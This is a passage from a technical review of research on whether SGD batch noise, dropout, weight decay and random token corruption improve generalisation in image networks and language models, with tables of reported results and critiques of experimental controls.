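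Geiping and colleagues also tried adding simple noise to the full-batch gradient. Additive noise lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, while multiplicative noise raised it to 79.25%. Neither came close to SGD's accuracy. However, the noise-free baseline was the short run of 300 updates, which had not fitted its training data. The test therefore shows that simple noise doesn't fix poor optimisation, but not whether some kind of noise could have added the last two points of accuracy.

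In a further control, SGD used the same small batches in the same order in every epoch, and accuracy fell only from 95.70% to 95.25%. This small loss seems to come from batch normalisation, which works better when the combinations of images change. With group normalisation, which treats each image separately, accuracy was 94.44% in a fixed order and 94.55% with reshuffling, again within the variation between runs. Most of SGD's advantage over the default full-batch run therefore came from updating on one part of the data after another, and hardly any came from drawing those parts at random each time.

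### Removing the random flips and crops

Full-batch training was still partly random, because the program flipped and cropped the images differently in every epoch. To remove this randomness, Geiping and colleagues either trained on the original images only or made ten randomly altered versions of each image before training and kept them fixed. With the fixed versions, full-batch GD computed every gradient over 500,000 images, while SGD used one of the ten versions in each epoch.

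| Training images | SGD | Full batch with all changes |
|---|---|---|
| New flips and crops in every epoch | 95.70% | 95.68% |
| Ten fixed versions of each image | 95.20% | 95.11% |
| Original images only | 90.07% | 89.17% |

With ten fixed versions of each image, full-batch GD matched SGD to within 0.1 points, though the full-batch figure comes from a single run. The only randomness in that run came from the starting weights and tiny rounding differences. Geiping and colleagues measured the rounding differences at a few parts in ten million of the gradient, whereas the gradients of two SGD batches differed by about 5%. In the setting with random flips and crops, full-batch training reached 95.66% accuracy when the graphics processors were forced to round identically every time, practically the same as without this constraint. Full-batch GD scored six points higher with the ten fixed versions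 than with the original images alone. Because the images didn't change during training, this gain came from the additional images.

On the original images, SGD reached 90.07%, 0.9 points more than full-batch GD. The standard deviations were 0.48 points for SGD and 0.24 for full-batch GD, so the difference is probably real but small. The tuning was uneven. SGD reached only 84.32% with default settings, and doubling its learning rate added almost six points, while full-batch GD kept the settings from the earlier experiments. Further tuning might have changed the order, and a comparison with default SGD alone would have made full-batch training look clearly better.

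### Replaceable noise

The result disproves the claim that neural networks need batch noise to generalise well. It also contradicts the expectation of Smith, Dherin and colleagues, who derived the penalty, that its benefit would break down for very large batches.

Batch noise may still have an effect. Full-batch GD needed a penalty modelled on that effect to match SGD, and without the penalty its validation error was higher at the same training loss. A little randomness may also have helped on top of the penalty. When Geiping and colleagues reshuffled the images between blocks in every epoch, accuracy rose from 95.68% to 95.91%. Neither this experiment nor the earlier test by Smith, Dherin and colleagues separates the two parts of the penalty.

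The result also may not extend to other tasks, because all the experiments used CIFAR-10 and convolutional networks. It held up well within those limits. With the same settings, two larger residual networks and a DenseNet did 0.3 to 0.4 points better with full-batch training than with SGD. VGG-16, an older design, did 0.5 points worse, though its SGD runs varied by more than that.

Full-batch training also takes much more computation than SGD. It made ten times as many passes over the data, but 39 times fewer updates. The penalty needs a second gradient for every block, which brings the total to roughly 20 times SGD's computation, and using the dataset with ten versions of each image raises that to roughly 200 times. Geiping and colleagues recommend SGD for practical use.

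### Networks found without gradients

Full-batch GD without noise still has the implicit bias of gradient descent. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) removed this bias too in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. Their "guess and check" method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, tests whether the network classifies all the training examples correctly, and starts again if it doesn't. They compared networks found this way with SGD-trained ones on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using LeNet, a small image network with over 10,000 weights.

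Drawing random weights until a network fits its training data is feasible only for tiny training sets. Random guesses match 16 two-class labels about once in 65,000 tries, and 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues used between 2 and 32 examples, and found that the randomly drawn networks classified new images about as well as networks trained with SGD. Good generalisation was not inevitable, because LeNet can also fit such a small training set while misclassifying 10,000 test images. To explain the result, they proposed the volume hypothesis: among all the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that generalise poorly. If so, any method that fits the training data would usually find weights that generalise well.

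The comparison included only networks with similar training losses, after their weights had been rescaled to a common size. Without this restriction, SGD would have looked much better, because random guesses rarely reach the lowest losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that the original study's large starting weights had held SGD back. They trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original study, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, against 82.8% for guess and check. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once every example is on the correct side of the boundary. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD stops improving while some examples are still close to the boundary. With a standard choice of smaller starting weights,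 SGD reached 96.3%. Smaller weights did not help guess and check, because rescaling a layer doesn't change which class the network predicts.

Peleg and Hein also varied the network's width and depth. Extra width helped SGD but made little difference to networks found by guessing, so they attribute that benefit to SGD. Extra depth harmed both about equally, which suggests the architecture was the cause. They ran SGD with batches of two and did not include a full-batch run in this comparison, so SGD's advantage over guessing could come from following gradients, from batch noise, or from both.

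The volume hypothesis may hold better for larger training sets. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images in ten classes. Guessing weights until a network fit the training data would take far too long, so they used a method from statistical physics. A random walk through the possible weights avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often, which lets it reach very rare networks and estimate how many networks have each combination. They then compared the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training example with the test accuracy from gradient training. Gradient training generally did better, but its advantage tended to shrink as the training set grew.

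These experiments suggest that the architecture alone accounts for part of the good generalisation. They don't measure how much batch noise contributes, since that requires a full-batch run that has fitted its training data.

### Full-batch comparisons from 2026

Several newer studies include a full-batch run, but not all of these runs are valid controls. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and reports a test accuracy of 85.52% for SGD with batches of 32 and 32.71% for full-batch GD. Johannsen takes this as evidence that noise plays a critical role, but the full-batch network classified only 36.7% of its training images correctly, while all the SGD networks reached 100%. It trained on 5,000 images instead of 50,000, at a learning rate of 0.001, and made only 80 updates in 80 epochs.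 Its generalisation gap of 4 points is by far the smallest in the study because it learned so little.

Johannsen's comparison between batch sizes is more informative, since all of those networks fitted their data. Without explicit regularisation, raising the batch size from 32 to 2,048 lowered test accuracy from 85.52% to 83.27%. But the runs all lasted the same number of epochs, so the small-batch runs made about 125,000 updates and the large-batch runs 2,000. Johannsen also set the learning rates by a scaling rule instead of tuning each one. The 2.25-point drop could come from less noise, from less training after the data were fitted, or from a poor learning rate.

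Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, made a better-matched comparison on a task with no images. A random logic circuit with five layers turns one string of 32 bits into another, and a network has to learn the circuit from 256 examples. They trained each network for a million updates with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, from the same five sets of starting weights. The small batches came either in a fixed cycle or in a new random order on every pass. These are the median shares of test bits that the networks predicted correctly:

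| Batch size | Fixed cycle | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74.34% | 74.53% |
| 32 | 73.85% | 73.65% |
| 64 | 73.97% | 73.93% |
| 128 | 73.86% | 73.87% |
| 256 (full batch) | 74.32% | – |

Every method fitted the training data, and they all generalised about equally badly. Guessing would get half the bits right, and fewer than 0.25% of the predicted strings were correct in all 32 bits. A gradient-free method that Elser and Lal designed for logical data learned such circuits almost perfectly when it had enough examples, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Neither small batches nor random order reduced the generalisation gap. All runs had the same number of updates, so the full-batch runs made more passes over the data, but this seems unlikely to have hidden a large benefit of noise. The study did not tune the learning rate for each batch size, so a small effect remains possible.

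SGD with small batches had higher test accuracy than full-batch GD in a study of shortcut learning, which is when a network relies on a feature that usually goes with the correct answer but doesn't determine it. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) used the task of telling the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, with 90% of the lower digits coloured red and 90% of the higher ones green. Full-batch GD and SGD with batches of 128 both reached 100% training accuracy and almost zero training loss. Test accuracy was 97.10% with full-batch GD and 98.06% with SGD, so SGD made about a third fewer errors. When they compared the gradients of the network's output for individual images, they found that the gradients grouped the images mainly by colour after full-batch training and mainly by digit class after SGD.

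Their explanation treats the training examples as players in a game, each pushing the network towards either the colour or the digit. Suppose that 10 of 100 examples push towards the digit. They make up 10% of a full batch. If the batches are random sets of 10, about a third contain none of these examples, so the batches that do contain any have about 1.5 on average, or 15%. Examples that push towards the digit therefore make up a larger share of the small batches they appear in than of the full batch, and can gradually shift the others towards the digit. Li, Gai and Zhang prove that full-batch training ends with every example pushing towards the colour, while training in small batches ends with every example pushing towards the digit. But the proofs assume that separate parts of the network handle colour and digit, and the two theorems rest on somewhat different conditions. The researchers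 also acknowledge that their model only approximates real batches.

Both networks in this experiment fitted their training data, unlike the network in Johannsen's full-batch run. The evidence is still weaker than the theory might suggest. Li, Gai and Zhang report a single accuracy for each method, with no range over seeds, and the difference is only one point. The test images also had the same colour bias as the training images, so a network could classify 90% of them by colour alone. Test images with the colours reversed would show more directly how far each network relied on colour.

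## Single-pass training, where batch noise stops helping, 2020 to 2026

Most of the image networks described so far were trained on each image dozens or hundreds of times. Large language models usually train on each piece of text only once or a few times, so they have little chance to overfit. In 2020, Wei and colleagues found that the fluctuations dropout adds to the updates no longer helped on 103 million tokens of text, an early sign that noise might be useless when overfitting is unlikely. In 2023, a direct comparison of fresh and repeated data showed the same for batch noise.

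### Why there is almost no gap to close

In single-pass training, the model has never seen the examples in a new batch, so its loss on them is an unbiased estimate of the test loss. The update then improves the model slightly more on those examples than on others, but no later pass adds to the difference. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) trained language models on about 20 tokens per parameter, without repetition. A model with 271 million parameters and no dropout had a training loss of 2.293 and a validation loss of 2.294. One with 503 million parameters had a lower validation loss (2.110) than training loss (2.140).

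With the gap near zero, noise can lower the test loss only by lowering the training loss too. Noise could in principle do this by leading training to a better region, as it did in phase retrieval.

Batch noise could also affect which model training reaches when several have the same loss. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues used simplified datasets to produce language models that all had the lowest possible pre-training loss. The models at flatter minima did better on later tasks. The paper also proves that batch noise favours flatter minima in language models.

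### Fresh and repeated data compared

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, trained three networks on fresh data and again on a smaller set that they repeated:

| Network | Fresh data | Repeated data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images modelled on CIFAR-10 | 50,000 of these images |
| ConvNext-T, a newer image network | ImageNet, ten passes with random flips and crops | A tenth of ImageNet, about 128,000 images |
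| GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters | C4, a large collection of web text | About 100 million tokens of C4 |

The experiments compared batch sizes after equal numbers of updates, averaging at least four runs for each setting. With repeated data, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first but levelled off at a higher loss than small batches eventually reached. With fresh data, large batches had a consistently lower loss.

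The ImageNet runs only approximate a single pass, because the network saw ten altered versions of each image. The evidence from training without repeated examples comes from the other two networks.

With fresh data, the extra examples in a large batch affect training only by making each gradient more accurate, so comparing batch sizes at equal numbers of updates is the right way to test whether noise helps. When Vyas and colleagues instead plotted the CIFAR-5m results against the number of examples, larger batches did worse with both fresh and repeated data.

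They also used a single learning rate for each task. This kept everything but the noise equal, but the rate may have been too high for the smallest batches. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the smallest batches do worse than of how much worse they do.

### Switching the batch size during training

Small batches could do worse on fresh data because their noise leads training to a poorer solution, or because it slows training on the way to the same one. Vyas and colleagues favour the second explanation. Their "golden path" hypothesis is that SGD follows the path noiseless gradient descent would take, with random deviations.

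To test it, they trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 updates, 60% of the run, and then switched to batches of 512 at the same learning rate. The loss dropped sharply and then followed, with a delay, the curve of a low-noise run that had used batches of 512 from the start. For example, if the switched run had the same loss at update 3,000 as the low-noise run had at update 2,500, it would stay about 500 updates behind. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m joined the low-noise curve without delay.

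Switching from large to small batches had the opposite effect, making the loss jump and then follow the high-noise curve. With repeated data, by contrast, Keskar and colleagues had found that when training switched from small to large batches affected how sharp the final solution was and how well it generalised.

Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the learned functions. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. If one model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.2.

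On CIFAR-5m, they raised the batch size from 32 to 512 after 1,500 of 12,000 updates. At equal loss, the switched model was soon about as close to a low-noise model as two low-noise models with different seeds were to each other. A model that kept the small batches was further from the low-noise model. The result was the same with GPT-2-small. Different seeds alone cause enough disagreement that they could hide a small effect of noise, but the CIFAR-5m result also held when all the runs started from the same weights.

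### How far theory supports a single path

Vyas and colleagues proved their hypothesis for a bowl-shaped loss and Gaussian noise of constant strength. In this case, SGD's weights, averaged over many runs, equal GD's at every step, and more noise can only raise the expected loss. For example, if the loss is w², w starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, one step of GD moves w to 0.8, where the loss is 0.64. With SGD, gradient noise with a variance of 1 adds 0.1² × 1 = 0.01 to the variance of w, which raises the expected loss to 0.65.

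This theorem's assumptions exclude the ways noise could help. If the loss is a single bowl, there is no better region for noise to move training into. Label noise and the hidden penalty work by moving training towards weights where the noise is weaker, which cannot happen when the noise has constant strength.

*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) examines two-layer networks that square the signal in each hidden unit and reach zero loss on a continuous set of weights. With small steps, single-pass SGD follows gradient flow on the expected loss and ends at the solution closest to its starting point, so noise plays no part in selecting the solution. However, small steps also make the noise negligible, so this result is little evidence about high learning rates. The deep linear networks of Corlouer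 and colleagues also fit the golden path, since noise delayed learning without changing its order.

Batch noise can still influence the kind of solution that a single pass reaches, even if it doesn't improve the loss. In the language model that Cattaneo and Shigida trained on unrepeated text, the batch size changed how Adam's settings affected the sharpness of the solution. Vyas and colleagues measured loss and predictions on the same kind of data as in training and did not test their models on other tasks, so batch noise may still make some difference there, as the work of Liu, Xie and colleagues suggests.

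### Whether the result is trivial

A small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss in single-pass training on CIFAR-5m. Vyas and colleagues cite this result against the objection that the outcome of the batch-noise experiments was obvious because regularisation cannot help when there is no generalisation gap. If a standard explicit regulariser can help in single-pass training, batch noise might have helped too.

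D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, explain why weight decay can help even when there is no generalisation gap. They trained ResNet-18 on between 10,000 and 5 million images from CIFAR-5m with a fixed amount of computation, so the number of passes ranged from 500 down to one. Weight decay improved the test error at both extremes. In the single pass, where there was no gap to reduce, it did so by speeding up training. In language models trained with Adam on almost unrepeated text, they found that weight decay had no regularising effect and worked like a change in the learning rate. It also prevented instability when training used low-precision numbers.

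The reply is sound, but only as an argument about optimisation. It shows that a method known as a regulariser can help even when there is no overfitting, not that single-pass training needs regularisation. It was therefore worth testing whether batch noise can also help without overfitting.

Weight decay doesn't always help either. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares a standard language model with a diffusion model, which learns by filling in masked text. Both had a billion parameters. In one pass over 96 billion tokens, neither gained anything from weight decay, and both converged faster without it. In 96 passes over 1 billion tokens, the diffusion model ended with better results with weight decay than without it.

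### Dropout in a single pass

In single-pass training, dropout still makes the training data harder to fit, but there is hardly any generalisation gap to shrink. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, measured the effect on BERT, which predicts masked words, and on two Pythia models, which predict the next token and have 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They used a dropout rate of 0.1 for BERT and 0.3 for Pythia.

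All three models reached a lower loss on held-out text without dropout. The Pythia models without dropout were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. After further training, the BERT model without dropout answered questions about a text more accurately and was very slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The harm grew with the dropout rate. On the larger Pythia model, averaged over three seeds, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

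Liu, Bauer and Manning also tried early dropout, using it for the first 35% of training and then turning it off, but the Pythia models still did worse than without any dropout. They offer no theory for why the same method had improved the fit in small vision models. They used the same optimiser settings with and without dropout, so better tuning might have reduced the harm.

Elhoushi and colleagues did tune these settings, in more than 2,400 training runs, but for stochastic depth, which also saves computation because it skips whole layers. These are the validation losses of a model with 906 million parameters, which reached 1.953 without dropout:

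| Training computation saved | Constant rate | Rate rising from zero | Rate falling to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.961 | 1.979 | 1.951 |
| 10% | 1.972 | 2.014 | 1.955 |
| 20% | 1.998 | 2.090 | 1.983 |

A constant rate raised the loss, as in the earlier results for ordinary dropout. A rate that fell to zero during training hardly raised the loss when it saved 5% or 10% of the computation. In larger models, the loss fell from 1.849 to 1.836 with 1.8 billion parameters and a 15% saving, but rose from 1.732 to 1.745 with 3.9 billion parameters and a 20% saving.

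The falling schedule resembles early dropout, although it removes layers instead of units and fades out gradually. Its main advantage is that training takes less compute. The 3.9-billion-parameter model also tolerated missing layers after training: with every other layer removed, its loss was 2.129, compared with 6.446 for the model trained without dropout. Removing layers can make the model faster to use, but this tolerance has nothing to do with the generalisation gap.

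### More updates from the same text

Small batches can still be better in single-pass training because they allow more updates on the same amount of text. In the GPT-2-small experiment, 4,800 updates with batches of 512 sequences use about 5 billion tokens. The same text would allow 38,400 updates with batches of 64. Each update is noisier, but together they can make more progress.

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) expresses this as an effective training time, which for one pass is the learning rate times the number of updates. The theory implies that, at a fixed learning rate, cutting the batch size to one eighth gives eight times the effective training time for the same amount of computation.

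In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) tested batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences on a model with 30 million parameters. They trained each run on 600 million tokens and tuned four optimisers separately for each batch size. All four did best with the smallest batches. Small batches also made the results less sensitive to the learning rate and to Adam's settings. They suggest this is because large batches need large steps, which rely on the slope at one point to predict the loss far away.

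Earlier studies had found that very small batches did badly with Adam. Marek and colleagues trace this to β₂, which sets how far back Adam averages squared gradients. With β₂ = 0.95, a gradient's weight in the average halves about every 13.5 updates. That is about 6,900 sequences with batches of 512, but fewer than 14 with a batch size of 1. To keep averaging over the same amount of text, they raise β₂ to the power of the new batch size divided by the old one. Going from 512 to 1 gives 0.95^(1/512), or about 0.9999. When they repeated one earlier experiment with only this change, batches of 16 and 32 performed as well as batches of 128 and 256.

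The same problem may have made small batches look worse in the GPT-2-small runs of Vyas and colleagues, which used Adam. It can't explain their CIFAR-5m results, because those runs used SGD with momentum.

### Small batches and the choice of optimiser

Plain SGD has a reputation for failing on language models, so nearly everyone trains them with Adam or a variant of it. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, found that how far SGD falls behind Adam depends largely on batch size. When they trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens, SGD with momentum came close to Adam with batches of 64 sequences but fell further behind as the batches grew.

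A batch size of 64 allowed about 40,000 updates, while one of 1,024 allowed only about 2,500. When Srećković and colleagues gave SGD more updates at the larger batch sizes, it caught up, so it had been slow rather than unable to learn.

They explain the difference using a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient and always moves by the same amount. Suppose the true gradient for a weight is 1 and the noise from a single example has a standard deviation of 10. With one example per batch, the sign is right about 54% of the time, so wrong steps cancel most of the right ones and average progress is 8% of a full step. With 100 examples, the sign is right 84% of the time and average progress is 68%. The average SGD step is the same at both batch sizes. Larger batches therefore speed up sign-based methods from the start, whereas SGD's early progress depends mostly on the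 number of updates.

With batches of 8 and 16 sequences, SGD beat Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. But Srećković and colleagues kept Adam's β₂ at 0.95 throughout, which is too low for such small batches according to Marek and colleagues' rule. This may explain part of SGD's lead.

Marek and colleagues got a more even result. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, SGD with a batch size of 1 and no momentum matched AdamW with a batch size of 512, and Adam with a batch size of 1 did better than both. But they had not tuned the AdamW run. On a 124-million-parameter model, where they tuned every learning rate, Adam did equally well with either batch size and SGD was slightly worse.

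These advantages of small batches come from faster optimisation, so they are not evidence of regularisation. They can still be useful in practice, because SGD without momentum stores only the weights and the current gradient, which lets a larger model fit into the same memory. However, very small batches leave processors idle. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps the hardware fully busy, which can be a few thousand tokens on a single device but many millions on the large clusters that train the most advanced models.

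## Random corruption when language data are repeated, 2023 to 2026

Single-pass training works only as long as there is enough text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the computation spent on training language models grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%. Developers can use the extra computation for larger models or for more passes over the same text, but either can cause overfitting. Researchers have therefore returned to regularising language models, often by corrupting their inputs at random.

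### The cost of repeating text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models and found that making a few passes over the same text worked almost as well as training on new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion.

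They also fitted a formula for how repeats lose their value. If a model trains on U unique tokens and then repeats them r times, the result is about as good as one pass over

U + 15U(1 − e^(−r/15))

fresh tokens. Four epochs (r = 3) are worth 3.7U, 16 epochs are worth 10.5U, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16U.

In the experiments, the test loss sometimes rose again when there were too many epochs or parameters, although according to this formula extra epochs never do harm. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately did not stop training early, so that they could see the overfitting, but they left the rise out of their formula. They expected suitable regularisation to prevent it.

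When training data are repeated, larger models reach their lowest loss after fewer epochs. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of several sizes on the same billion tokens, without weight decay or dropout. The loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after about four for one with 2 billion.

### Diffusion models on repeated text

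Most language models predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead predicts masked tokens from the unmasked ones on both sides. The share of tokens masked is random, anywhere from none to all. The training program draws new masks every time it presents a text, so the model is rarely trained on the same masked version twice.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 left-to-right models on small collections of web text. With 100 million unique tokens, the best left-to-right model reached a validation loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and showed no sign of overfitting. Diffusion needs much more computation to reach its lower loss. After a single epoch, at the best model size for one epoch, its loss was 10.65, compared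 with 7.07 for left-to-right training.

Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the advantage to the many orders in which a diffusion model learns to predict tokens. They first tried masking tokens for a left-to-right model and dropping some of its attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. Neither lowered the validation loss. They then trained left-to-right models on the same text in several token orders. The loss fell as they added orders, and with 16 it came close to the diffusion model's.

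Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, instead attribute the diffusion model's advantage to the random masking itself, which they call token dropout. They compared a diffusion model, an ordinary left-to-right model and a hybrid that received randomly masked text but still predicted the next token from the earlier ones. The models had 0.6 billion parameters and were trained for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. The ordinary model's validation loss began to rise after about 28 epochs, while the hybrid's kept falling and was almost identical to the diffusion model's. Masking 10% of the tokens did not fully prevent overfitting, but masking 30% did.

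The reason for the disagreement is unclear. Prabhudesai and colleagues removed tokens by blocking attention to them, while Gao and colleagues blanked out their inputs. The two groups also used different model sizes and amounts of text.

Gao and colleagues also tried ordinary regularisers on the left-to-right model. These are average accuracies on six tests of language understanding and general knowledge:

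| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right, weight decay 0.1 | 46.83% |
| Left-to-right with masked inputs | 47.98% |
| Diffusion | 48.08% |
| Left-to-right, weight decay 0.5 | 49.95% |
| Left-to-right, dropout rate 0.1 | 51.30% |

The dropout in the last row, applied only to the layers between the attention layers, gave the best result, although dropout had raised the loss in single-pass training. But stronger weight decay, which involves no randomness, also beat diffusion, so the usual weight decay of 0.1 may have been a poor control for judging the benefit of random masking.

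### Strong weight decay as a control

Kim and colleagues had already found that the usual weight decay was far too weak for repeated data. They trained on 200 million tokens and tuned the weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters. For models with 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters, it was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 3.2 shrinks every weight by 0.32% per update.

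The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million under the usual weight decay, but with the tuned values the loss fell steadily as the models grew. This supports Muennighoff and colleagues' expectation that regularisation could prevent the harm from excess parameters.

Kim and colleagues also trained several copies of a model that differed only in their random starting weights and data order, then averaged the copies' predictions. Extrapolating from their results, they estimate that a single model of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.43, while averaging an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models would reach 3.34. Varying the data order alone gave most of the benefit. The best settings for large groups used more epochs and less weight decay than those for a single model, so each copy overfitted more. With those settings, the estimated loss fell to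 3.27.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison between diffusion and left-to-right models with weak and strong weight decay. They used 100 million unique tokens. Weak decay was 0.1, and strong decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 1.6 for the other two. These are the validation losses:

| Parameters | Left-to-right, weak decay | Diffusion, weak decay | Left-to-right, strong decay | Diffusion, strong decay |
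|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.47 | 3.58 |
| 257 million | 3.88 | 3.60 | 3.42 | 3.48 |
| 664 million | 3.82 | 3.68 | 3.37 | 3.39 |

At 257 million parameters, the diffusion models led the left-to-right models by 0.28 with weak weight decay but trailed them by 0.06 with strong decay. The left-to-right models gained more from the change partly because Xu and colleagues also retuned those models' learning rate and number of epochs, whereas they changed only the weight decay for the diffusion models.

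The losses of left-to-right and diffusion models are not strictly comparable. A left-to-right model assigns a text an exact probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A diffusion model can fill in the text in many orders, and its probability for the text is an average over all of them. There are too many orders to calculate this average, so researchers use the average of the losses for the separate orders, which is at least as high as the true loss.

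The reported loss of a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss, because it averages the losses over the different orders in which a text can be filled in. Suppose there are two orders, and the model gives the text a probability of 0.4 in one and 0.1 in the other. The average probability is 0.25, so the true loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. The reported loss is the average of the losses for the two orders, 0.92 and 2.30, which is 1.61.

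With weak weight decay, this upper limit was already below the left-to-right loss, so diffusion's lead was real. With strong decay, the diffusion model's true loss could be above or below 3.42. Xu and colleagues also report the lowest loss at any epoch for diffusion but the final loss for left-to-right training, which slightly favours diffusion. They conclude that weak regularisation of the left-to-right models explains most of the advantage that earlier studies reported for diffusion.

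### Masked inputs on top of strong weight decay

Random masking could still be useful in combination with strong weight decay. To test this, Xu and colleagues developed masked-input regularisation (MIR) for left-to-right models. Each update has four steps:

1. The program computes the ordinary loss for predicting each next token in a clean text.
2. It draws a masking rate between 0 and 50% for the text and masks tokens at random at that rate.
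3. It computes the loss for predicting the same next tokens from the masked text.
4. It multiplies the second loss by 0.4, adds it to the first, and updates the weights.

The deterministic counterpart leaves out the second loss but keeps the same weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs. Both versions use dropout at a rate of 0.1, so the counterpart still has some randomness, and any benefit of MIR is in addition to the effects of dropout and strong weight decay.

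MIR lowered the average validation loss over five seeds from 3.347 to 3.317 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens, which is a reduction in perplexity of about 3%. The loss fell for every seed at all five model sizes. The average improvement was about 0.006 for the smallest model (72 million parameters) and about 0.03 for the two largest. Xu and colleagues chose the masking rates and the factor of 0.4 using the largest model on the same data, which could exaggerate the benefit slightly. But the same settings also lowered the loss on computer code at every model size.

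They estimate that training without MIR would need about 1.3 times as much unique data to match it at budgets of 200 to 400 million tokens. They got this figure by extrapolating both methods to models of unlimited size. On their fitted curve for training without MIR, 30% more data lowers the loss by 0.08 to 0.09, but the improvement they measured in their largest model with 100 million tokens was only 0.03. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the extrapolation.

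The evidence from other tests is weaker. The largest gain was ten percentage points on a set of yes-or-no questions, but the model without MIR scored 45% on them, below the 50% expected from guessing. MIR also needs roughly twice the computation per update, so it makes sense only when text is scarcer than computing power.

### Random tokens in place of masks

A training program can also replace tokens with random ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared this with masking in a left-to-right model with 150 million parameters and 75 million tokens of web text. The model always had to predict the original tokens, and the researchers measured the validation loss on clean text:

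| Corruption during training | Lowest validation loss | Epoch of lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| 15% of tokens masked | 3.910 | 28 |
| 5% replaced | 3.912 | 20 |
| 15% replaced | 3.841 | 28 |
| 30% replaced | 3.865 | 44 |
| 5% replaced, with reversed texts and more distant targets | 3.805 | 68 |

The combination in the last row reversed half of the texts and sometimes required the model to predict a token up to five places ahead instead of the next one. A special token at the start of each text indicated the direction and distance. Replacing 15% of the tokens worked well alone, but combining it with distant targets gave a loss of 3.995, hardly better than with no corruption. Chen and colleagues suggest that too many wrong tokens make a distant target almost impossible to predict.

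They offer two reasons why replacement beat masking. A mask shows the model exactly where information is missing, whereas a random token can look genuine, so the model has to use the context to judge whether it is. Masks also never occur in the clean text used for testing.

Masking clearly helped here, although Prabhudesai and colleagues had found no benefit in a model of similar size. Their negative result is therefore unlikely to be due to their model's small size.

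The main weakness of Chen and colleagues' experiment is its low weight decay of 0.033. Kim and colleagues' best value for a model of this size was 0.8, about 24 times as strong. Masking lowered the loss by 0.105 in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Xu and colleagues' masking method, MIR, lowered the loss of a 140-million-parameter model by 0.003 with a weight decay of 0.8, in the run for which they give exact figures. The two masking methods differ, but the comparison suggests that stronger weight decay could have provided much of the benefit that Chen and colleagues got from masking.

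### How replacement changes predictions

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, explain the effect of replacement using artificial text in which each token depends only on the one before it. Suppose the model sees a token c and has to predict what comes next. If c is genuine, the next token follows the usual probabilities after c, written P. If c is a replacement, it gives no information about the next token, and the best prediction is the average frequency of each token in the corpus, written π. The model can't tell which case applies, so its best prediction is a mixture:

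Q = αP + (1 − α)π

Here α is the probability that c is genuine. If p is the replacement rate, π(c) is the frequency of c in the corpus, and q(c) is the probability that a replacement happens to be c, then

α = (1 − p)π(c) / [(1 − p)π(c) + p q(c)]

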